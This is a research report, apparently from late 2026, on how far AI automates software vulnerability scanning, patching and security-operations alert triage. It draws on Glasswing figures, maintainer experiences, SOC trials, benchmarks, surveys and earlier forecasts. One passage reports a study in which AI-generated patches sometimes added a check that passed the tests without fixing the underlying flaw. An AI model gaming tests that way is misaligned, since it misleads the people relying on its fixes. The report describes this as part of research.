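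For the rest, one of six outside firms reproduced the flaw, decided whether it was real, rated its severity and wrote a report. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, a very high rate for a scanner, given NIST's complaints in 2008 about false findings. But they have reviewed only 17%, and Anthropic sends them the apparently serious ones first, so the rate may be quite different for the other 31,590. Anthropic also counts a finding as valid even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it.

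Most of the published flaws are memory errors, which usually have a clear test, such as a crash. The others include a login bypass in Rocket.Chat, a messaging server, and a permissions flaw in Gitea, a system for storing code. Finding such flaws without a crash as a guide weakens the test-oracle objection, at least where the intended rule is as obvious as "users must log in".

Some security experts doubt the whole account. In his Schneier on Security post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. Anthropic does publish a ledger that first lists each finding as a hash, a short code computed from its details. Once the details come out, anyone can check that Anthropic hasn't changed them, but the details of most findings are still secret.

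### Twice as many recorded flaws

The clearest sign that these tools work is the number of flaws in the public record. Organisations around the world assign each publicly reported flaw a number in a system called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). They recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

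Much of the rise is recent. Olivier's *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database held 45,207 flaws for the year by early August. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 93,450 published by November 9. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly rate more than doubled after July, from about 6,500 to about 15,000.

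No single programme explains this. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's flaws, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Software companies have found many more by searching their own code. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). It fixed 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports another 1,093 fixes in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100. A year earlier, Microsoft was fixing about 100 a month.

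The number of flaws found is a poor measure of danger. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Loupia's report. The total has doubled, so if the extra flaws were all trivial, that share would have fallen by about half, and they don't seem to be. The number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from perhaps 700 a year to 1,400. *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles* describes an earlier VulnCheck study, which found that attackers exploited 1.3% of the flaws that AI had found, about the same share as for flaws found in other ways.

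These shares could still rise, since attackers may take months to use a flaw and defenders may take longer to notice. But if attackers only ever use one or two flaws in a hundred, a company gains a great deal by knowing which to fix first. Finding more flaws doesn't show which those are, and the people who decide now have twice as many to sort through.

### Checking and rating the findings

People still do most of the checking, and they are falling behind. Anthropic said on October 8 that its models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and that people had reviewed about 6,000 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By November 2, the models had found almost 9,000 more, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more.

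Anthropic responded with its Open Source Security Scanner, launched the same day, which searches a project at the maintainers' request and leaves them to check the results. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered several of its totals in November because many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings. The contest systems also struggled to judge whether two reports described the same flaw. Most of them failed to tell apart five planted flaws on different lines of the same function.

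The best-known complaints come from curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on an enormous number of devices. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described five findings from Mythos, all marked as confirmed. Hours of checking showed that three were wrong, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. By November, the curl team had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. VulnCheck counts 19 that the team judged not to be vulnerabilities (76% of the 25 it had assessed), six that it confirmed as low severity, and nine that it had yet to assess.

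Outside firms confirm 94% of findings while curl's developers reject 76%, partly because nobody had vetted the scanner's curl reports in advance. Curl is also a single project that security researchers have searched for years, so it may have fewer serious flaws left to find. The two groups also use different criteria. Firms check whether a fault exists, which they can settle by reproducing it, while maintainers judge whether it gives an attacker anything, which depends on how people use the software and what the project promises to protect against. If a program crashes when its owner enters invalid text in a settings file, it has a bug, but many projects wouldn't call that bug a vulnerability.

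Severity ratings have a similar problem. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own code, but the outside firms also disagreed with many of the model's ratings. By May they had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical, and they agreed with the rating for only 62%. When about nine in ten findings are rated high or critical, the ratings are little help in deciding what to fix first.

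Invalid and trivial reports take up time that maintainers could spend on fixes. Anthropic says that some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, a change Cornelißen attributes to what the project calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that checks every finding and attaches a proof before reporting it. The search has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has an interest in the comparison, and 120 reports are much easier to handle than 5,000. Still, his results suggest that maintainers will act on AI findings if someone else checks them first.

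### The backlog of fixes

Very few of the flaws Anthropic has reported have been fixed. According to Poireault, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger and marked only 15 more as fixed.

Those numbers make the backlog look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 fixes because it includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. By that measure, fixes rose from 421 to 629 between Garrity's two reviews, so the apparent standstill mostly reflects how Anthropic labels its entries. Many of the reports are also new. The number sent to maintainers has more than doubled since September, and the industry customarily allows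 about 90 days before publishing a flaw. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some reason to be harsh about a competitor's free list. But even 629 fixes are only 12% of the 5,087 reports.

Fixing is much faster when the people who find the flaws also own the code. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its Firefox flaws, and Microsoft ships more than a thousand fixes a month. Companies that used Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, patched over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after it opened to business customers. Anthropic's explanation is that these companies were repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The backlog is therefore partly due to a shortage of paid staff, and money could reduce it without better AI. *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed $35 million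 in credits to open-source security work in August, but credits pay for more AI use and not directly for maintainers' time.

AI can often fix simple flaws as well as find them, but it is less reliable on hard ones. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well two leading models of mid-2026 could patch six serious and complicated flaws under a range of conditions. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and left the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged. Few patches succeeded. Many protected only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

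Experts had found the same faults in patches that older models wrote for flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so their results don't describe the average flaw, and newer models may do better. But a bad patch can pass every automatic test, because blocking one triggering input doesn't prove that the flaw is gone. Scanning therefore largely loses its main advantage over monitoring when the task is to write a fix.

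Installation is falling behind too. Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft's huge releases are straining the teams that test updates before their companies install them. Only one of October's 1,400 flaws was already under attack. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra recommends starting with the 26 Microsoft flaws that the US government had listed this year as known to be exploited. Delay is risky because unpatched flaws have become the most common way into a victim's systems, according to Verizon's yearly report on breaches, as summarised in Le Monde Informatique's *Les failles non corrigées deviennent le principal vecteur d'attaque*.

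### Each step against the three dates

The table gives a judgement for each step as of December 2026.

| Step | Capability date | Adoption date | Unattended date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching machines to known flaws | Passed long ago | Passed long ago | Passed for the scan, though people still interpret the results |
| Finding new flaws in code | Passed for memory errors, probably in 2025 or 2026; unclear for flaws in business rules | Passed among the largest software makers; unknown for others | Passed for the search itself |
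| Confirming that a flaw is real | Passed where the flaw can be triggered in a test | Unknown | Not passed |
| Rating how much it matters | Not passed | Unknown | Not passed |
| Writing a fix | Passed for simple flaws only | Under way at companies that own their code | Not passed |
| Installing the fix | Passed long ago | Common on phones and browsers | Passed on those devices, but not on most company networks |

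The capability date for finding new flaws is the least certain entry in the first column, because neither DARPA nor Anthropic compared human experts with machines on the same code. The evidence that the date has passed comes from Cloudflare and Mozilla, where the model found hundreds of flaws that the organizations' own experts had missed, even though they knew the code well. That evidence seems strong enough for memory errors, although both organizations are partners in Anthropic's project.

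There is less evidence on adoption. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces Claude Security public beta to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports, from the company's own account, that hundreds of organisations had used Anthropic's scanner by the end of April. That is a tiny share of the organisations that write software, although other companies sell similar tools and a few large makers produce much of the software that everyone else runs. Since August, business customers have also been able to run scans with the stronger Mythos 5 model, but they see only its findings and can't use the model directly.

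The date when scanning will run unattended depends on which steps need a person's approval. Nobody approves each step of a search, and the contest showed that a system can run for days on its own. A person usually steps in before a finding is reported or a fix is applied. Google and Anthropic have had experts check reports before sending them, except where maintainers agreed to take them unchecked. According to CyberScoop, users of Anthropic's scanner still approve the changes it proposes. Removing that approval would be technically easy, but few owners of important software would want to, because even the best team in DARPA's final got one patch in six wrong.

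## How far has threat monitoring been automated?

By late 2026, AI systems could do much of the searching and writing in an alert investigation, but people still made most of the decisions. The main exception was triage, where a Microsoft product closed some alerts it classified as harmless without human review. The evidence is weaker than for scanning, partly because companies that sell monitoring tools ran or supported much of the research.

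Trials with analysts, benchmarks and surveys of SOCs each measure something different about how well AI does this work.

### Trials with analysts

The most informative trial is Microsoft's test of its own AI agent for sorting suspicious emails reported by employees (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). About 12% of the emails in a random sample from Microsoft were malicious. In the trial, 167 outside analysts each sorted 25 emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had arranged them.

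The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the study, so Bono planted some mistakes. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. This imitated an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and is right about 80% of the emails it flags, which is close to the rates Microsoft measures on large samples.

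Analysts with the agent found between 3.1 and 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The higher figure assumes a perfect agent, and the lower one assumes 80% accuracy and more malicious emails. About four-fifths of the gain came from reading fewer emails, because the agent closes those it classifies as harmless. The gain is partly calculated, because analysts in the trial read the whole queue and Bono then counted only the emails the agent would have shown them.

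When the agent had cleared a malicious email in one of the planted mistakes, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Those who saw the verdict still caught more than half of these attacks, although Bono concludes that having people review cleared emails is of little use because they usually agree with the agent. A SOC that wants people to check its agent should probably hide the agent's verdict from them.

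A rough comparison using Bono's figures suggests that, on the narrow task of identifying malicious emails, the agent catches about as many as an analyst working without AI, with far fewer false alarms. The analysts caught 79% of malicious emails, but only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious. The agent scores about 80% on both measures in Microsoft's own tests. If a person reviews everything it flags, the share of flagged emails that are malicious rises to 88%, but the share of malicious emails caught falls to 70%, because people wrongly overrule some correct verdicts. However, the analysts were sorting another company's email, and the study had only 11 different malicious emails.

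People with AI assistance also did better in a trial of harder cases, though its results are less clear. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident response experience to ordinary tools or an AI product from Dropzone AI. They investigated unauthorised access to cloud storage and failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. The AI group was 45% faster on the storage case and 61% faster on the logins. Dropzone supported the project, although the association denies that the company influenced the content.

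The association's press release reports accuracy gains of 22% and 29%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% against 86% for the storage case and 85% against 81% for the logins, which are relative gains of 13% and 5%. The two accounts may use different measures, but the smaller figures are safer to rely on. Both cases were escalated alerts in which a person had to confirm a malicious finding, so the trial provides little evidence about dismissing harmless alerts, which is most of triage.

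Experiments with prepared cases also leave out much of what makes real alerts difficult. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university SOC and built an AI assistant there. The assistant searched the logs, looked up addresses and devices, and drafted a report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real alerts. They reused at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%.

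Much of the disagreement arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the assistant lacked. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts weren't worried because they knew that students often run their own devices on a university network, but the assistant couldn't learn this from any of its tools. In another seven cases, the assistant judged an alert malicious and the analyst judged it harmless. Banstola and colleagues count one of these as a clear mistake by the assistant and the other six as judgement calls.

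Analysts also wanted evidence they could check quickly. In the first four weeks, they used the assistant on only three of the alerts in the study. It then began attaching screenshots of its sources, and they used it on 105 in the next nine weeks. Its heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, but the estimate relies on their memory of how long manual work took. The study had no control group, and analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant.

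An earlier Microsoft study of real SOCs, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), linked adoption of the company's AI assistant to faster incident resolution but couldn't establish that the assistant was the cause.

### What AI can do on its own

Benchmarks test AI without an analyst, and their results depend heavily on how much help the task gives the AI. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, results also depended on how the agents divided the work. The five common designs they tried missed at least 40% of the alerts that came from attacks, while their own design missed 3.1% with the same language model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

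In the new design, one agent gathers evidence and gives a verdict. A second agent, which can't see the first agent's private reasoning, looks for evidence against the verdict or gaps in the search. A third acts as judge and decides or orders more searches. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. Asking an agent to review its own answer did more harm than good. In one of the common designs, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

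The new design sent 18.4% of the 1,247 alerts to analysts and would have closed the other 1,018 or so by itself, including seven that came from attacks. That would greatly reduce analysts' work, but the attack alerts in this benchmark are unusually easy to separate from the rest, because two rules account for nearly all of them. A much smaller model did about as well with the same design, which also suggests that the task is fairly easy. The 40% figure is just as poor a guide to late 2026, because today's models are much stronger than GPT-4.1.

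An agent can reach a correct verdict without investigating anything. *SIR-Bench* (2026) uses 794 test cases, based on 129 incident patterns, to test for "alert parroting", in which an agent restates the alert without finding new evidence. The grader assumes that nothing happened unless the agent provides evidence that wasn't in the alert.

Other benchmarks test agents on finding facts instead of giving verdicts. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to search 57 tables of logs from a Microsoft cloud environment. The researchers mapped the connections between pieces of evidence and generated 7,542 questions from the map. Each question gives the agent one piece of evidence and asks for another, which may be several steps away. Tsegai and colleagues describe CyberSOCEval as covering malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports, which is less than the whole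 job its name suggests.

The best AI agents score very high on tests of security investigation. Splunk, which sells SIEM software, published the logs and questions from its Boss of the SOC competition in 2017. They cover a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave AI agents the logs and 31 of the questions. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. The run cost about $29.

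However, the model earned 50.0% when it saw only the questions and had no access to the logs, so its training data probably contained some of the answers. Two other results are better evidence:

| Model | Score with the logs and other tools | Score from the questions alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |

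Terra and Fable 5 could recall few of the answers, so they must have found most of them by investigating. But the agents had help, because every question indicated what to look for, and 23 of the 31 came with the answers to earlier questions. The scores also vary between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% at first and 78.8% after OpenAI changed the status of the test account, and Kassianik and colleagues can't tell whether that change caused the drop.

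The same study tested whether spending more money helps, both on the investigations and on security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese model, solved 76% of the puzzles with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86% with a limit of $2.10. On the investigations, doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. That fits the argument that extra attempts help most where the answer is easy to check. But GPT-5.5 gained more from extra money on the investigations than on the puzzles, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

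Threat hunting, the search for intruders that no alert has flagged, is harder because the agent has no starting point. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) splits the work into 30 tasks, and models did better when guided through fixed steps than when they chose their own approach. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), in an updated version, describes a 2026 benchmark by Chona and colleagues in which agents must find the times of malicious events in raw Windows logs without guidance or hints, and the leading models "fail badly".

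Stronger models have come out since then, so that result may already be out of date. Still, it contrasts sharply with the results on Splunk's questions. An agent that can find the address behind a known attack may be unable to tell that an attack happened, which a SOC needs to know first.

### What SOCs use

Surveys find that AI is common in SOCs, but their estimates of how common differ. The SANS Institute, a security training company, surveyed 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. The other 43% use it less formally, often because individual analysts choose to.

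*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of 250 surveyed security leaders and practitioners run AI in their SOC and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Kohgadai's company, Prophet Security, sells such tools. A survey in *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025*, by the technology advisory firm Gartner (2025), put the share piloting or using AI agents for threat detection and response at 42%.

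Much of the difference comes from what each survey asked. An analyst who occasionally pastes a log entry into a chatbot could count towards the 79%. A better estimate of the share of SOCs that use AI as an established part of their work is 35% to 40%, though even that includes teams whose software only summarises alerts.

None of these figures shows how many alerts close without a person. A SOC whose AI closes 1% of alerts counts the same as one whose AI closes 90%. Dropzone AI advertises an "autonomous SOC analyst" that investigates every alert within 3 to 10 minutes, and claims more than 200 organisations as customers. These are the vendor's own figures, and an investigated alert may still need a person to close it. The amount of unattended triage and its error rate will remain unknown until someone independent counts the alerts that software closes alone and has analysts recheck a random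 sample of them.

In a survey by the vendor Prophet, 72% of teams running AI reported cutting investigation time by at least a quarter, but 46% of teams that had built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them. Prophet has an interest in both findings because it benefits if companies stop building their own tools.

In many SOCs, nobody would triage the alerts that AI could take on. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* describes a survey of 1,450 security professionals by Vectra AI, a detection company, in which 63% of alerts went unaddressed. If that is roughly right, an agent that misses one attack in five could still be better than leaving those alerts unread. It would also save less labour than vendors suggest, because nobody was triaging those alerts before.

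Threat hunting and incident response are partly automated. In Crowley's survey, 38% partly automated their hunting with mainly vendor-provided tools, which was the most common approach. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* reports that, in a separate SANS survey, 39% had adopted automated incident response and 37% trusted AI. Swimlane sells automation software, and the 39% may include fixed playbooks with no AI judgement.

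Practitioners worry about trusting AI too much as well as too little. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC staff's views on language models, identifies over-reliance as a central concern. The Microsoft trial supports this concern, since a wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss an attack.

Keeping people in the process is also expensive. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) simulated the costs and savings of using language models in a SOC. Most arrangements lost money, partly because analysts had to check the output and redo what the model got wrong. With the most accurate models and little uncertainty about their performance, a SOC that kept its usual checks could recover an upfront investment worth about 10% of its normal operating costs. That figure rose to only 20% when redoing failed work cost nothing, but to between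 80% and 90% with full autonomy.

If this is right, most of the savings come from removing human approval, and companies will have a strong financial incentive to remove it. But the simulation assumes that the final work is as good as a human's, which a cautious SOC manager would doubt. Casoria and colleagues also conclude from earlier research that existing deployments still have little autonomy.

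### Has the "autonomous SOC" arrived?

Vendors and Gartner disagree less about autonomy than their wording suggests, because they are mostly talking about different things. Vendors have been selling autonomy for some time, while Gartner's *Predict 2025* is subtitled "There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC".

Vendors usually use "automated" to mean that software does a particular job without waiting for a person. In SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026), Mike Nichols of the software company Elastic describes the company's "Alert Zero" goal as a security operations center (SOC) in which only validated, real threats reach analysts. That would automate triage but leave the analysts in place. Aubley goes further in *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026), arguing that AI should both detect and fix threats because people can't keep up with attacks that run at machine speed.

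Gartner defines a fully autonomous security operations center (SOC) as one that needs no people. It expects that "humans will always contribute critical skills to the SOC" and recommends using AI to help staff rather than replace them. The summary of Gartner's *SOC automation challenges and the reality of AI integration* (2025) says full autonomy is impossible because of new threats and the need for human oversight. An October 2025 Gartner note, reprinted by the security vendor Sangfor, says AI agents can support triage, investigation and hunting, and some can carry out a response. It also says they can't replace human operators and that their claimed benefits are "mostly unproven".

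*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) provides a scale from 0 to 4 that helps separate the two claims. At level 0, a model gives a single response. At level 3, a system plans and acts with little oversight, and at level 4, it plans, acts and learns continuously. An agent that investigates alerts and closes the harmless ones is roughly at level 3 for that job. Gartner denies that anything like a level 4 system will ever run the whole SOC.

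Both claims can therefore be true. According to a vendor's summary, Gartner's own *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC* describes the junior triage analyst's job as being absorbed into "AI-supervised case validation". If a SOC stopped employing people to sort alerts but still had engineers, investigators and a manager, Gartner's prediction would hold even though most of the original work was gone.

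The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* makes a weak case against autonomy when it argues that complete automation is impossible because it would require flawless accuracy. People make mistakes too, and analysts without AI missed 21% of the malicious emails in Microsoft's trial. A company choosing between them and an agent will care about which makes fewer or cheaper mistakes.

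A better objection is that nobody has shown that agents close alerts safely across a whole SOC. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) similarly argues that fast verdicts need stronger evidence before an agent closes an alert, citing the 2023 breach of 3CX, a maker of business phone software. Attackers had hidden malicious code inside the company's own software, so a program that customers had good reason to trust set off the alerts.

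This objection is strong today, but it is no reason to rule out autonomy later. A company could collect the missing evidence by rechecking closed alerts for a few years.

### Why closing an alert comes before shutting down a server

Companies let software close alerts before they let it shut down important systems, mostly because closing alerts takes far more staff time. Prophet's survey found a mean of almost 1,000 alerts a day, although the median was only about 100. At five minutes each, 1,000 alerts would take 83 hours of work a day. A decision to take a server offline might come up a few times a month. Automating that decision would speed up the response to an attack but save hardly any labour.

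Mistakes are also much easier to notice when software shuts something down. Customers complain within minutes if it takes a payment server offline without good reason, but the company may never discover that it wrongly closed an alert. Companies therefore seem to decide what to delegate to software based on whether they would notice a mistake, as well as how much harm it would do.

Designers have built this caution into their tools. The university's assistant could read logs and tickets but couldn't change anything, so a failed run wasted an investigation but did no other harm. Its users were also cautious about taking action, deleting its recommended action in 34 of 108 cases and never adding a stronger one.

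Speed is the best reason to automate response. Casoria and colleagues cite a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that in 2024 intruders took an average of 48 minutes to spread beyond the first machine they entered. That is enough time for an analyst at a desk to approve a response, but it may not be enough if the analyst has to be woken first.

Vendors have therefore started with actions that are easy to undo. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product that automatically contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts when its confidence is high. If software locks an account by mistake, an employee loses access to email until somebody unlocks the account. So some kinds of response may run unattended before most investigations do, even though response comes after investigation.

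### Where each step stands

These are judgements as of December 2026. They take half of organisations with a SOC as the threshold for adoption.

| Step | Capability date | Adoption date | Unattended date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting records and raising alerts | Passed long ago for known patterns | Passed long ago | Passed, though people maintain the rules |
| Triage | Probably passed for reported phishing emails; unclear for most other alerts | Probably not passed for AI within a defined workflow | Reached by some products for narrow kinds of alert; extent unknown |
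| Investigation | Unclear, despite high scores on guided questions | Probably not passed; AI mostly gathers evidence and drafts reports | Not passed |
| Hunting | Not passed on the latest evidence, which may be out of date | Partly automated tools are common | Not passed |
| Response | Passed for carrying out simple actions; unclear for choosing them | Probably not passed; 39% by one vendor's account | Passed for some cheap, reversible actions; not passed for shutting down important systems |

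The entry for investigation could change fastest. Models that score around 90% on Splunk's questions may already be as good as a skilled analyst, but Kassianik and colleagues didn't test people on the same questions under the same conditions. A direct comparison on unpublished cases could settle the capability date in a few weeks. It would need to include harmless cases, because an agent that always assumes an attack would do well on Splunk's questions and badly in a SOC.

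The date when triage can run unattended is harder to determine. Microsoft's product shows that a company is willing to let software close one kind of alert. Reported emails suit this well because a SOC receives many of them and the evidence is mostly in the email itself. A SOC receives fewer alerts about, for example, an employee copying files at midnight, and much of the evidence needed to judge them is outside the alert.

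## What did experts predict before 2023, and how well have those predictions held up?

Before 2023, experts predicted fairly well which cybersecurity tasks software would take over first. They were worse at explaining why, and hardly any gave a date that can be checked. A forecast can be right about the order, the date or the reason and wrong about the rest, so it helps to score the three separately.

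Almost no forecasters compared monitoring with scanning directly. They usually compared attack with defence or ranked whole jobs, so we have to infer what their claims imply for the two tasks.

### The machine that came last

The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines attacked and patched software written for the contest, gave forecasters their first hard evidence. According to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the final followed three years of work and offered nearly $4 million in prizes. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points against 262,036 for the runner-up. Communications of the ACM reports that less than 11% separated the highest score from the lowest.

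The scoring used availability, meaning whether a team's programs kept working, as a multiplier, so a team that protected a program by breaking it could lose much of what it had earned elsewhere. Mayhem won despite a serious problem of this kind midway through the game.

Mayhem found flaws without machine learning. According to *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021), its two main methods were fuzzing and symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and works out which values would make the program crash. Mayhem then produced and installed patches using rules the team had written. The team did use machine learning to generate fake attack traffic, which fooled opponents into wasting time.

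Mayhem then entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where it was the first machine to play against human teams. It finished last of 15, but its 72,047 points were only 2% below the fourteenth-placed team's total and 37% below the winner's, according to the organisers' final scores (LegitBS, 2016). It had also pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Its opponents were some of the best hackers in the world, so a machine that nearly matched the weakest of them was probably better than most people who do this work. However, the organisers had changed the game drastically that year, and Mayhem might have done worse in the usual format.

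In DARPA's announcement, Mike Walker, who ran the challenge, called it "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed was possible. He later described it as only a first step towards full automation. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* is more ambitious and lists expert-level analysis and repair of software, at machine speed and across whole organisations, among the benefits the agency expected.

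DARPA gave no year for that. Automated analysis arrived about nine years later, at least for memory errors, but automated repair has arrived only for simple flaws. The contest had shown that a machine could carry out every step on specially written programs. That result was a good guide to what was possible, but it gave little indication of how soon machines could do the same on ordinary software.

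In 2021, Musser and Garriott noted that experts disagreed about whether teams in a new contest would find more use for machine learning. Teams did find more use for it in the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, when language models accounted for most of their systems' advantage over ordinary fuzzing.

### Attackers first

Forecasters soon turned to what attackers might do with AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had 26 authors from universities, research institutes, OpenAI and the security company Endgame. Two years later, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined each step of a cyberattack to see where machine learning would help.

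In *Automating Cyber Attacks*, Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) expected machine learning to help first with spearphishing, the sending of deceptive messages tailored to a particular person. They thought it would probably also help find vulnerabilities, although they called this a matter of debate and expected people always to have a significant role. Over a longer period, they expected the most from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Such a system might one day plan its own route through a network.

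The predicted order was right. The language model GPT-3 could imitate a writer's style from a few examples by 2020, but Google's Big Sleep didn't find its flaw in SQLite until 2024, and the very large searches began in 2026. The claim about people is harder to score because Buchanan and colleagues didn't define a significant role. People still check most findings before anyone acts on them, but they don't need to direct each step of the search.

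Buchanan and colleagues doubted that attackers would use machine learning widely, mainly because ordinary automation already did what most attackers wanted. NotPetya, a destructive Russian program that spread by itself in 2017, caused billions of dollars in damage with little more than a common password-stealing tool and a known vulnerability. This argument gets weaker as AI tools become easier to use, and they accepted that it might not last.

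They also pointed to a lack of data. To imitate a company's emails, an attacker would need a large collection of them, which would usually mean breaking into the company first. An attacker who had already broken in would have little need for the imitation. This argument was sensible for models trained for one job, but it applies much less to a language model trained on public text. It never applied to searching open-source code, which anyone can download.

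Buchanan and colleagues were also unusually alert to the risk of predicting too late. They recalled that some experts had expected computers to need another decade to beat the top Go players, but it took less than two years. Observers then predicted that machines would take five years to master the video game StarCraft II, and they took eighteen months. Given these examples, Buchanan's team thought it unwise to rule out a usable reinforcement learning system for cyber operations within a few years, though they didn't know when the technique would change the field. Reinforcement learning did become important, but mainly as a way to train language models on problems with checkable answers, rather than to train agents by having them attack simulated networks, as the team had envisioned.

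### "Incremental" unless something changed

In a 2021 study, also for CSET, Musser and Garriott asked the same question about defenders. Their study comes closest to a direct comparison of scanning and monitoring, because they rated how far new AI methods could transform each of several tasks. The table compares some of their ratings with the evidence from late 2026.

| Task | Potential for transformation, as rated in 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
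| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing | Medium-high | AI finds memory errors in very large numbers |
| Sorting bug reports | Medium | People still do most of the checking and are falling behind |
| Rating the severity of flaws | Medium-low | AI rates far more flaws as serious than maintainers do |
| Putting alerts in order of priority | Medium | Works for reported phishing emails; unclear for most other alerts |
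| Detecting attacks accurately | Low | False alarms are still a serious problem |

Musser and Garriott's predictions have held up well. They ranked searching for flaws above sorting alerts, and both above accurate detection. They also expected severity ratings to improve less than the search for flaws, which is roughly what happened.

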